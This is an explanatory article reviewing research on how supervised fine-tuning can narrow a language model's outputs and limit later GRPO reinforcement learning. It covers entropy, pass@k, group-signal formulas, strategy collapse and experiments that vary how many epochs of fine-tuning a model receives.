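# How supervised fine-tuning can limit later reinforcement learning in language models

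## Why supervised fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning, and what can go wrong

A large language model is a program that takes text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and writes by picking tokens one after another. Developers first train it on large amounts of ordinary text, then adapt it to particular work, such as solving mathematics problems, in a phase called post-training. For models meant to reason in writing before they answer, post-training usually has two steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce worked examples. Reinforcement learning (RL) then has the model attempt problems itself and raises the probability of attempts that earn a reward.

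SFT followed by RL became the common recipe after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) disputes many developers' assumption that the model with the best score after SFT will also be the best one after RL. In some of the paper's runs, a model that SFT had improved ended up substantially worse after RL than one that had skipped SFT. The paper also notes that in industry separate teams often run the two steps, each tuning for its own scores, which makes it hard to trace a drop in performance that appears only at the end to the step that caused it.

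### Learning from examples

SFT needs a set of prompts with an answer to each. For reasoning, an answer consists of a reasoning trace (the written steps) and then the final result. A stronger model, the teacher model, often writes the traces. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

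Loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), averaged over the example set

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t of the example answer, and π is the policy, which is the model treated as a probability distribution over answers. If the model gives the example's next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the loss. A probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training lowers the total loss by raising the probability of the exact token in the example at every position.

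Because the probabilities at each position sum to one, raising the probability of the example's token takes probability away from the alternatives, including those that would have led to a correct answer by another route. The loss also gives every token equal weight, so a token in a stock opening phrase counts as much as one in the decisive algebraic step. Each additional epoch, or full pass through the examples, shifts probability further toward the examples' tokens.

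### Learning from attempts

Most research on this question uses an RL method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In each step, the current model writes a group of complete answers, called rollouts, to a problem. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per problem, and Kang and colleagues used 16. A checker then scores each rollout. *DeepSeekMath* trained a separate model for this, while later work on mathematics mostly gives a score of 1 if the final answer matches a known correct one and 0 if it doesn't.

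Suppose two of the eight rollouts in a group are correct, so the average reward is 0.25. GRPO subtracts that average from each reward, which gives each correct rollout an "advantage" of +0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantages.

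The original method also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.43, which turns the two figures into +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objected that this gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always or nearly never solves, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy, and it can add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint (a saved copy of the model after SFT). Kang and colleagues set that penalty to zero.

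If all eight rollouts are wrong, the average reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and, apart from any such penalty, the model learns nothing from the problem. Every advantage is also 0 if all eight are right. How much the model can learn from a group depends on how much the group's rewards vary, and mathematical analysis makes this relation exact.

*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and RL as weighted versions of the same calculation. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed set and every token has a weight of 1. In GRPO, the text comes from the current model, and the weight can be positive or negative depending on the reward. RL can therefore reinforce only what the model writes. If SFT has narrowed the range of text the model writes, RL starts from that narrower range.

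### Measuring what a model could still learn

The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, researchers sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and apply a formula from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021):

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

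C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones, so the fraction is the share of draws that contain no correct answer. For example, if n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three answers, and 56 of them contain only wrong ones. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Pass@3 can also be estimated from the measured pass@1, which is 0.2 here, as 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, or about 0.49. The 2021 paper shows that this second method gives estimates that are too low on average, whereas the formula is right on average for any n of at least k.

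Two hypothetical models show why the choice of measure matters. Model A always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the other half, while model B has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. A scores 0.5 on pass@1 and B scores 0.3, but on pass@16 A still scores 0.5 and B scores more than 0.99. If both are then trained using GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem, A learns nothing because the answers in each group are either all right or all wrong. Nearly all of B's groups contain both right and wrong answers, so B can learn. Kang and colleagues, following earlier work, describe GRPO as compressing pass@k into pass@1, meaning that the model learns to do reliably what it could already do sometimes. They add that researchers still dispute whether GRPO can also find solutions that the original model could not.

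Entropy measures variety more directly, one token at a time. If p(v) is the probability the model gives to token v, the entropy at that position is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over the vocabulary

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one of the four has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy drops to 0.17, and the model will write nearly the same thing each time. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats entropy as a direct proxy for the variety of reasoning paths a model can sample. The proxy is imperfect because a model that gives "so" and "thus" similar probabilities has high entropy at that point, even if it would use the same method after either word.

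RL tends to lower entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the drop mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which come from rollouts that scored above their group's average. If SFT has already left a model with low entropy, the model starts RL with less room for variation.

### What supervised fine-tuning contributes

Despite these risks, developers use SFT because RL can work poorly without it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when DeepSeek tried RL alone, training was slow and the model produced badly structured answers that mixed languages. A round of SFT beforehand (a "cold start") fixed these problems. Format matters because the checker has to find the answer before it can judge it. In the experiments in *SFT or RL?* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2025),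 a rollout earned 0 if the checker could extract no valid answer, however good the reasoning. SFT also makes some early rollouts correct, and without correct rollouts RL has nothing to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 has a 1.6 percent chance of containing a success. If SFT raises the rate to one in ten, the chance becomes 81 percent. In some experiments, RL without SFT fails outright. Still, Yu and colleagues call the benefit "conditional rather than universal". In work they review on vision-language models, which take images as well as text, SFT helped RL mainly where the base model (the model before SFT) was weak.

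### Three failure modes

In their discussion of earlier work, Kang and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues for the claim that models can overfit to patterns and artifacts of the SFT data and then generalize poorly while exploring during RL. They cite *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that carelessly assembled data may lack variety in reasoning strategies or lean toward simple problems, which leaves the model with biases that stifle exploration. Exploration here means producing varied attempts during RL, some of which may earn a reward that the usual attempt does not. In that passage, Kang and colleagues present the loss of exploration as a result of overfitting and poorly chosen data. Elsewhere they describe it as a separate harm caused by too much SFT, and it deserves separate treatment because it can arise from perfectly good examples.

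Overfitting to dataset artifacts means the model has learned a pattern in the examples that doesn't help solve the task. Suppose all the examples come from a contest whose answers are always whole numbers. After many epochs, the model has learned to end on a whole number. During RL, it is given a problem whose answer is 7/2. It reasons correctly to 3.5 but rounds to 4 in all sixteen rollouts. Every rollout gets a reward of 0, so the rewards give the model no indication that rounding was the mistake.

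A more concentrated policy explores less during RL, whichever approach it favors. Suppose the base model tries to solve a certain counting problem by listing cases 90% of the time and by using a recursive formula 10% of the time. Its list always misses a case, but the formula works. Among sixteen rollouts, one or two will probably use the formula, and GRPO will make it more common. Long SFT on correct examples that happen to favor listing could reduce the formula to one attempt in a thousand, so RL would almost never sample it.

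The content of the example set can skew the strategies a model learns and the difficulty of the problems it is prepared for. Suppose the set contains only short exercises, and every trace reasons forward from the given facts and stops after four lines, with no checking or backtracking. During RL, the model then gets an olympiad inequality that can only be solved by working backward from the goal. Its sixteen attempts may differ a great deal in wording and algebra, so its entropy looks healthy, but they all reason forward and stop early, so none of them solves the problem.

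In each example, every attempt in the group fails, which is partly why researchers find the three failures hard to tell apart, but the remedies differ. A shorter SFT run might fix the counting problem, but it would do little for the inequality because no trace in the SFT set works backward.

### A claim to be tested

The sources that Kang and colleagues cite support the list less firmly than the wording suggests. Chen and colleagues ran SFT followed by GRPO, but only on vision-language models. Running SFT on 25,000 examples before GRPO lowered the final average over six mathematics benchmarks from 32.5 to 19.8 for an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, and from 30.7 to 25.7 for the corresponding base model. In another run, models given SFT began RL with higher rewards than a model without it (about 0.20 against 0.05 for one of them) but finished lower, at about 0.35 against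 0.5. A loss of exploration would produce this pattern, but Chen and colleagues inferred the loss from scores and reward curves and did not measure how varied the rollouts were. Alternatively, SFT may simply have damaged the models before RL began, since the same amount of SFT by itself lowered the average of a related 3-billion-parameter model from 31.8 to 21.6.

Guha and colleagues ran more than a thousand controlled experiments on how to build an SFT set, but they ran no RL, so their results cannot show that a skewed set stifles exploration in RL. Drawing programming questions from sixteen sources instead of the best two lowered the average score after SFT from 41.3 to 36.4. This seems to count against variety, but it does not refute the claim about exploration, because variety of question sources is not the same as variety of reasoning strategies. Keeping the questions that another model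 rated hardest, or those that drew the longest responses, raised scores. This fits the worry about easy problems, but only for SFT itself.

So the list is best read as a set of hypotheses, some with stronger evidence than others. In their own experiments, Kang and colleagues vary the SFT and then run RL to completion, which tests parts of the list far more directly than the works they cite.

Mathematical analysis can show how a narrow policy must affect RL under stated assumptions, but real models may not meet those assumptions. Experiments come closest to showing cause. Researchers give copies of one model different amounts or kinds of SFT, run the same RL on each copy, and compare the results. These comparisons take a lot of computing time, with single RL runs of up to five days in Kang and colleagues' work, and they are easy to get wrong. Yu and colleagues note that longer traces may also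 differ in structure, difficulty and teacher, so a gain that looks like an effect of length could be due to any of these. They also report that Limozin and co-workers traced some apparent advantages of newer methods over plain SFT-then-RL to bugs in the training software. With the bugs fixed, plain SFT-then-RL did best.

Measuring properties of a fine-tuned model, such as its entropy or pass@k, takes less compute than an RL run. These measurements can show that low variety and poor RL results go together, but the correlation does not establish the cause. Damage visible after SFT is also not always permanent. Hu and colleagues describe studies in which RL recovered part of the performance lost during SFT on out-of-distribution tests, meaning tasks unlike those in training. Recovery was incomplete when SFT had continued to the point of severe overfitting.

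Testing a fix can give indirect evidence about the cause of a problem. If a change meant to keep the policy varied during SFT leads to a better model after RL, lost variety was plausibly part of the problem, unless the change also altered something else. Reports from AI laboratories cover larger models but offer fewer controlled comparisons. Kang and colleagues contrast two of these reports: DeepSeek reported that initial SFT is necessary for RL, while Meta warned in its report on Llama 4 that too much SFT may constrain RL. The two findings are compatible, since a model could need some SFT before RL and still be constrained by too much of it.

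## What the mathematics predicts

GRPO learns only from differences in reward between rollouts for the same problem. A short calculation of how often these differences occur is the strongest part of the theoretical case that SFT can harm later RL.

### When a group of rollouts carries no signal

Let p be the chance that one rollout solves a given problem, and g the number of rollouts in a group. Each reward is 1 or 0. If the rollouts are independent, they all succeed with probability p^g and all fail with probability (1 − p)^g, so

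P(all rewards agree) = p^g + (1 − p)^g

Every advantage in such a group is zero. In the other groups, the advantages are larger when the group splits more evenly. If a fraction m of the group succeeds, the variance of the rewards within the group is m − m². Across many groups, m averages p, and m² averages p² + p(1 − p)/g. Subtracting one from the other gives

Expected reward variance = p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

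This is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

Aphale and Liu (2026) prove both formulas in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* and use the first to derive a threshold success rate, below which more than half of all groups carry no signal. For g = 8 and small p, the p^8 term is negligible, so the threshold solves (1 − p)^8 = 1/2, which gives p = 1 − 2^(−1/8), or 0.083. The threshold is 0.159 for groups of 4, 0.042 for groups of 16 and 0.021 for groups of 32, so doubling the group size roughly halves it. Because the formula is symmetric, most groups of eight also carry no signal when p is above 0.917, but the model has little left to learn at that success rate.

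Larger groups alone can restore the training signal for a model far below the threshold. At p = 0.02, 85% of groups of eight agree, but only 27% of groups of 64 do. The larger groups need eight times as many samples, which may be more than a developer will accept, but that limit is practical rather than mathematical. Aphale and Liu therefore go too far when they conclude that larger groups alone are not enough for such a model.

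### Why an average score hides the signal

In these formulas, p is the probability of a correct answer on a single problem, but developers usually look at the average over many problems. Suppose two checkpoints both average 50%, and each samples eight answers per problem. If the first has p = 0.5 on every problem, about 99% of its groups contain both right and wrong answers. If the second has p = 0.99 on half the problems and p = 0.01 on the other half, only about 8% of its groups are mixed, and its expected reward variance within a group is about 25 times smaller (0.0087 against 0.219).

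The general rule follows from averaging p(1 − p) over problems. If p̄ is the average success rate and V is the variance of p from one problem to the next, then

Average signal = [p̄(1 − p̄) − V] · (g − 1)/g

The average score determines the first term but not V. Suppose further SFT produces a third checkpoint with p = 0.99 on 60% of the problems and p = 0.01 on the rest. Its average is 59.8%, so a developer who selects the checkpoint with the highest score will choose it, even though only 8% of its groups are mixed. Aphale and Liu put an average over test problems into the formula. The true share of groups without signal on those problems is at least as high as the formula's result, and the share may be different on the RL training problems.

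Independence is the safest assumption, because rollouts sampled separately from the same policy are independent even when they begin with the same words. The formulas fail when rewards give partial credit, because two wrong answers can then earn different rewards. The variance formula also applies only to versions of GRPO that don't scale the advantages. The original method divides them by the group's standard deviation, which gives every mixed group an average squared advantage of 1. For that method, the share of mixed groups is the better measure.

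A more serious gap is that the formulas treat each problem separately and at a single point in training. In training, an update on one problem changes the model's behavior on others. Learning from the second checkpoint's 8% of mixed groups might raise p from 0.01 to 0.1 on problems where the model was stuck, which would strengthen the signal. The calculation can't show whether this would happen. Aphale and Liu tested the threshold in training runs on two coding models, and those runs are covered with the experiments on how long SFT lasts.

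Some RL runs fail even though their gradients (the direction and size of the update computed from the rewards) are large. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found that over-trained checkpoints had much larger gradients throughout RL than moderately trained ones, yet their weights moved less and their rewards improved less, perhaps because successive updates pulled in conflicting directions. This is evidence against reading the formula to mean that runs fail only when the gradient fades away. It is still consistent with the formula itself. Aphale and Liu prove that the expected squared size of the gradient is at most B² · p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g, where B limits how strongly any one rollout can pull on the model's weights, and B can differ between checkpoints.

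### Which strategies survive

The group formulas take p as given. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, analyze what SFT and RL do to p when a model has several ways to attack a problem. In their simplified model, the policy picks a reasoning strategy z from a fixed library and then writes an answer y using it:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

A strategy is valid for a problem if it can lead to a correct answer. Both choices depend on numerical features of the problem, which training cannot change. Cheng and colleagues also assume that the training problems have no features in common, that SFT uses one correct demonstration per problem, and that training continues until the policy settles. The RL objective includes a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. They study the limit in which this penalty becomes very small but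 not zero.

The theorems predict that, on a training problem, SFT moves all of the model's probability onto the demonstrated strategy, while RL removes the invalid strategies and keeps every valid one the model already had, in the original proportions. Suppose the base model uses recursion on a problem 30% of the time and a symmetry argument 10% of the time, both valid, and uses methods that fail the other 60%. RL would lead it to use recursion 75% of the time and symmetry 25%, while SFT on a demonstration that uses symmetry would lead it to use symmetry every time.

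Cheng and colleagues compare SFT with RL and do not analyze one followed by the other, but their result implies a limit on RL after SFT. RL that starts from the SFT checkpoint can only reweight what the checkpoint already produces, and recursion now has probability zero. No amount of RL will help on a similar problem where only recursion works. Real SFT stops long before the probability reaches zero, so the practical claim is only that recursion becomes too rare for RL to sample it often. The theorem explains why p becomes small, and the group formula gives how much a small p hinders RL.

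The prediction that RL keeps every valid strategy holds only on the training problems. On new problems, RL can cause forgetting too, because the only strategies that survive are those with the most total support from related training problems. Suppose a new problem resembles two training problems equally, that strategies A and B work on one of them, and that B and C work on the other. B has support from both, so only B survives on the new problem, even if C is the only strategy that would solve it.

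Even on the training problems, the guarantee depends on the KL penalty. Cheng and colleagues note that without it, the policy collapses onto whichever valid strategy was most likely at the start. Many actual runs, including those of Kang and colleagues, have no such penalty. In those runs RL narrows the policy by itself, and SFT determines which strategy starts out most likely. This does no harm if the demonstrated strategy generalizes best.

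*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that when RL can reinforce every correct answer, each one gains probability in proportion to what it had, so an answer that starts at 30% gains three times as many percentage points as one that starts at 10%. When RL can reinforce only the correct answers it has sampled, rarer ones are less likely to gain. If a correct answer never appears in the sample, it loses probability to the answers that did, just as a wrong answer would. A strategy that SFT has made rare is therefore the most likely to disappear during RL.

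For each of 240 questions, Cheng and colleagues also compared 16 real solutions from a 14-billion-parameter base model with 16 from the same model after RL. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. This narrowing fits the theory, though the strategies were described by an AI model. However, 12.7% of the solutions after RL used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 solutions to the same question. Those strategies may have been rare in the base model, or RL may have assembled them from parts, which a fixed library cannot represent. On BoxNet, a task on which the base model rarely succeeded, RL raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The theory allows this too, because reweighting can make a rare strategy common enough for sampling to find.

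The same experiments support the SFT theorem less strongly. SFT on mathematics demonstrations broadly reduced performance outside mathematics, as the theorem would suggest, but the SFT version of the 14-billion-parameter model still beat the RL versions on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The theorem also assumes that training does not change the model's features, but real SFT does. A demonstration may also teach a step that the model can use in several strategies.

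### What ideal reinforcement learning would do

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy has a known form: the probability of each answer is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that everything sums to one. For rewards of 0 and 1, this means that the final chance of success on a problem is

p·exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p·exp(1/β))

The success rate after ideal RL depends on the starting policy only through p, its initial success rate on the problem, and rises with p. If SFT raises p even slightly, ideal RL ends higher on that problem, however little variety remains in the model's outputs. With β = 0.1, ideal RL raises a success rate of 0.1% to about 96%. At the same starting rate, actual GRPO with groups of eight would find a correct rollout in fewer than one group in a hundred. The formula therefore predicts no harm from SFT unless SFT has driven p to zero.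 Practice differs largely because RL has to find correct answers by sampling, a problem that any argument starting from the ideal policy assumes is already solved.

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, start there. They prove two results, and neither is that SFT lowers the reward a model reaches after RL. The result for SFT followed by RL concerns the SFT loss. Suppose SFT has matched the distribution of example answers perfectly and RL then reaches the ideal policy. RL changes the loss on the SFT examples by

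log E[exp(r/β)] − E[r]/β

where r is the reward and E is the average over the example answers. This can't be negative, because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality). If half the example answers earn 1, half earn 0 and β = 1, the loss rises by 0.12.

In other words, a model that fits the examples perfectly can only fit them worse once it changes. This is no reason for a developer to worry, since the purpose of RL is to change the model. If every example answer is correct, r is always 1 and the increase is exactly zero. People would most like to apply the theorem to reasoning models, but it is weakest there because developers often keep only correct traces.

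The other result is that SFT after RL lowers the reward. Niu and colleagues assume that RL has ended at a peak in reward, that any move away from the peak lowers the reward in proportion to the distance, and that SFT moves the model by at least some minimum amount. The result follows almost immediately from these assumptions. In practice, RL usually stops short of a peak, so SFT on good examples might raise the reward.

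The experiments trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. When GRPO followed two epochs of SFT, the SFT loss rose above the base model's. When SFT followed GRPO, accuracy dropped to about 67%, slightly below the base model's 69%. Both results are consistent with the theorems, but they don't show whether RL would have reached a higher reward without SFT. Testing that would require comparing the same RL run from the base model and from the SFT checkpoint.

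### Entropy and the reward ceiling

If sampling is the bottleneck, a measure of variety such as entropy might show how far RL can go. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, ran RL on 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and recorded entropy H and validation accuracy R along the way. A simple curve fitted the results:

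R = −a·exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. As entropy falls to zero, accuracy rises toward a ceiling of b − a. In runs of 2,400 update steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

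The ceiling, b − a, does not depend on starting entropy, so SFT does not lower it merely by using up entropy before RL begins. Aphale and Liu, however, write that a model's initial entropy determines the ceiling. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, a model that starts at H = 0.5 has an accuracy of 0.305 and one that starts at H = 0.1 has 0.468, but both approach 0.5. On a fixed curve, low starting entropy means only that the model has already made most of its gains. To lower the ceiling, SFT would have to change a or b. It may well do so, but Cui and colleagues' main experiments could not show this because they started from base models.

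Cui and colleagues also derived why entropy falls. To a first approximation, the change in entropy in one step is the negative of the covariance between a token's log-probability and its probability-weighted advantage. Entropy falls when likely tokens earn high rewards and rises when unlikely tokens do. In their measurements, the covariance stayed positive and was larger on easy problems, which suggests that entropy falls faster on those problems. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared a similar covariance approximation with the measured change in entropy between successive checkpoints, and the approximation predicted the correct direction in 42 of 44 cases.

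The covariance formula has held up better than the curve, but it has limits. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards at random, which makes the covariance zero on average. The formula then predicts constant entropy, but entropy changed. They attribute this mainly to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can move the policy. The formula leaves clipping out, and in their analysis clipping by itself reduces entropy. They also found that lower entropy alone does not guarantee better performance, so the curve does not show that developers can control performance simply by changing entropy. Cui and colleagues had also seen signs of this. In their experiments, a bonus for high entropy kept entropy steady but did not outperform their other runs, and a KL penalty that kept entropy steady reduced accuracy.

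Cui and colleagues say the curve may not be universal, and it does fail on some tasks. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) trained small models as agents on tasks such as searching for information and shopping on a simulated website. Entropy rose sharply late in training while rewards stalled or collapsed. The curve cannot describe such a run, because it shows entropy only falling as accuracy rises.

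*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives the curve a theoretical basis but changes what H means. Cui and colleagues' equation implies that log(b − R) rises linearly with token entropy, with a slope of 1. The 2026 paper derives a linear relationship with strategy entropy instead, and its slope can differ from 1. The two entropies can move in opposite directions. In one of the paper's examples, strategy entropy drops from 2.77 to 2.14 while token entropy climbs from 6.85 to 7.27, because the policy settles on fewer strategies but varies more within them. A developer who monitors token entropy after SFT could therefore miss the loss that Cheng and colleagues' theorem describes.

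### From certainty to failure

A model with low entropy can still be accurate. If it always writes the same correct solution, it has an entropy of zero and a perfect score. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded only low entropy, without checking the answers, and reasoning still improved. Gai and colleagues found that a penalty on entropy improved results on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, but hurt them on Countdown, a number puzzle. They attribute the difference to the number of correct solutions a problem has, since variety helps when there are many. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from RL runs, describes some low-entropy runs as "productive sharpening" and advises reading entropy together with validation scores.

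As a model becomes more certain of its answer to a problem, the probability p that it answers correctly moves toward 1 if that answer is right and toward 0 if it is wrong. RL has nothing to improve when p is 1, and it can't help when p is 0 because the model never samples a correct answer to reinforce. Confidence after SFT is therefore not enough to predict a poor result after RL. The prediction also requires an explanation of why the model became confident in wrong answers to many of the RL problems.

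In one such argument, Aphale and Liu suppose that the correct continuation has probability p and that the wrong continuations share the rest in fixed proportions. If p is small and the wrong continuations are not too spread out, entropy rises with p. At p = 0.02, for example, this holds as long as they are no more spread out than about 49 equally likely tokens. Low entropy would then suggest a low success rate. But SFT also changes the proportions among the wrong continuations. In one of the two models that Aphale and Liu trained, longer SFT lowered entropy and raised pass@1 before RL, the opposite of what the argument implies.

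In that model, the success rate of the longest-trained checkpoint fell during RL. Missing signal does not explain this decline, because a group without signal does not change the policy, so the formulas predict that a model will stall rather than get worse. Aphale and Liu attribute the decline to leftover momentum in the optimizer (the part of the training software that updates the model's weights) and to weight decay, which routinely shrinks those weights. Their experiments do not isolate the effect of either one.

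A mismatch between the SFT examples and the RL problems, as in the earlier example of whole-number answers, can cause confident errors more directly. Longer SFT then makes the model more certain of the same habit on both the examples and the problems. Importance weighting of the SFT loss, one of the proposed repairs, targets a related mismatch between text the teacher wrote and text the model writes itself. RL may also make confident errors harder to notice. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that the more severely entropy collapsed, the less well a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

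## Experiments that vary how long supervised fine-tuning lasts

Researchers can test whether long SFT harms later RL by starting the same RL from several checkpoints along one SFT run. Such experiments can't separate the kinds of damage, because extra epochs can teach a model the quirks of its examples, narrow its output and fix it on the examples' strategies at the same time.

### Too little SFT

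RL needs many samples when it starts from a model that almost never succeeds. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) recounts a proof by Foster and co-workers that, in the worst case, the number of answers RL with a KL penalty has to sample grows at least in proportion to C or exp(R/β), whichever is smaller. Here C is the largest factor by which the ideal policy raises the probability of any answer above its starting value, R is the maximum reward, and β is the strength of the penalty.

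With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, C is about 960 if the starting model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. If SFT first raises the success rate to one in ten, C drops to about 10, which lowers this bound nearly a hundredfold even though the model still fails most of the time.

A near-zero score after RL can have causes other than too little SFT. Yuan and Xie used RL to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on logic puzzles in the usual format, which gives the model the full list of its earlier moves. It solved 2.5% of Sokoban puzzles and 0.2% of Futoshiki puzzles. With the same RL algorithm, it solved 76% and 75% when it worked from the current state of the puzzle instead.

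Too little SFT can also leave a model with a half-learned habit. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught models that already reasoned well in text to run Python code partway through a solution. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on traces from the larger GPT-OSS-120B and started RL from the checkpoints after 1, 8 and 16 epochs. Early in SFT, the model called the tool often but with little benefit. It repeated checks, got stuck in loops and reached its length limit before answering, and its accuracy dropped. RL from the one-epoch checkpoint eventually collapsed. The researchers think that RL, which rewarded only the final answer, amplified the bad habits.

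Kang and colleagues saw a similar dip in mathematics without tools. As they gave the 12-billion-parameter model Mistral-NeMo more SFT examples (in this series, the shortest in the dataset), its score before RL first fell below that of the original model and then rose above it. The score after RL followed the same pattern but took more examples to recover. If a small amount of SFT leads to a worse result after RL, a developer may conclude that SFT is harmful when more of it might have improved the result.

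### Repeating the same examples

Kang and colleagues used more than a million GPU hours for experiments on three models. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on mathematics examples from the Llama-Nemotron dataset, with traces by the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They then ran RL on the training problems of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. For Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-base, they took SFT examples from the AceReasoner1.1 dataset and RL problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. The two "Instruct" models had already been through their makers' post-training, so their epoch counts include only the SFT that Kang and colleagues added.

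Every RL run lasted three epochs. The final score is pass@1 averaged over 64 repetitions and seven mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH-500, Minerva, AMC, two sets of problems from the American AIME competition, and a set of olympiad questions.

Two of Kang and colleagues' choices affect how to read their results. For each SFT setting, they repeated RL at least four times, tested several checkpoints from each run, and reported the best score. That score is roughly what a careful developer could achieve, but reporting it alone hides runs that peaked and then got much worse. They also limited SFT examples, rollouts and test answers to about 8,000 tokens. Reasoning traces from teachers like DeepSeek-R1 can be much longer, so a model that has learned to reason at its teacher's length may reach the limit before answering and get no credit. Some of the apparent harm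 from SFT could come from this limit.

When SFT repeated the same examples, Mistral-NeMo's score after SFT kept improving for up to four epochs, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. The paper also reports that eight epochs, which took four times the SFT compute of two, gave a better model after SFT but a visibly worse one after RL. In a more extreme case, SFT raised Qwen3-4B's score far above the base model's but lowered its score after RL. In a separate series that added new examples instead of repeating old ones, Qwen3-4B's score after RL stayed about the same however many examples it had trained on.

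Repeating examples can also help. Kang and colleagues compared one epoch on a full set of examples with two epochs on half of it, keeping SFT compute constant. In most of their experiments, two epochs on half the data gave the better model, both after SFT and after RL. On this evidence, a developer with 100,000 traces and enough compute for a single pass would usually do better to train twice on half of them.

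The results are consistent with a single pass leaving the model undertrained, a second pass mostly fixing that, and further repetition mainly doing harm. The paper also contains exceptions. On the MATH-500 benchmark alone, some Llama3-8B models trained on more varied, unrepeated data scored 5% lower after SFT than models trained on repeated data, but 5.94% higher after RL. Some models in that series also differed in learning rate (the size of each weight update), so repetition may not fully explain the difference. A second pass tends to help, but a different dataset could reverse that.

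### Two coding models

Aphale and Liu isolated the effect of repeating data more cleanly. They fine-tuned two base coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 5,000 problems with traces from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They saved checkpoints between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs and ran 400 steps of GRPO from each, with eight sampled solutions per problem and no KL penalty. A solution earned a reward only if it passed every test. They ran the main comparisons three times, with different random seeds.

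To choose RL problems, they sampled 16 solutions to each candidate problem from a middle checkpoint and kept the problems it solved between 1 and 14 times. This selection should have favored the middle checkpoint if it favored any, so it probably doesn't explain why the checkpoint with the shortest SFT did best during RL.

They tested the models on 40 programming tasks from a benchmark called HumanEval+. During RL, they sampled 20 answers per task every 50 steps. They also ran a larger evaluation before and after RL, with 128 answers per task. These are the averages for Qwen:

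| SFT epochs | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 before RL, larger evaluation | Pass@10 after RL, larger evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.663 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.660 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.700 | 0.553 |

In Aphale and Liu's main result, peak pass@10 falls from 0.806 to 0.481 as SFT gets longer, while pass@1 before RL rises from 0.151 to 0.187. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 would have picked the worst start for RL. In one seed that they describe step by step, the one-epoch model peaked at step 250 and stayed close to its peak. The 5.8-epoch model was at its best at the first test, at step 50, and by step 200 its pass@1 had fallen from 0.085 to 0.020.

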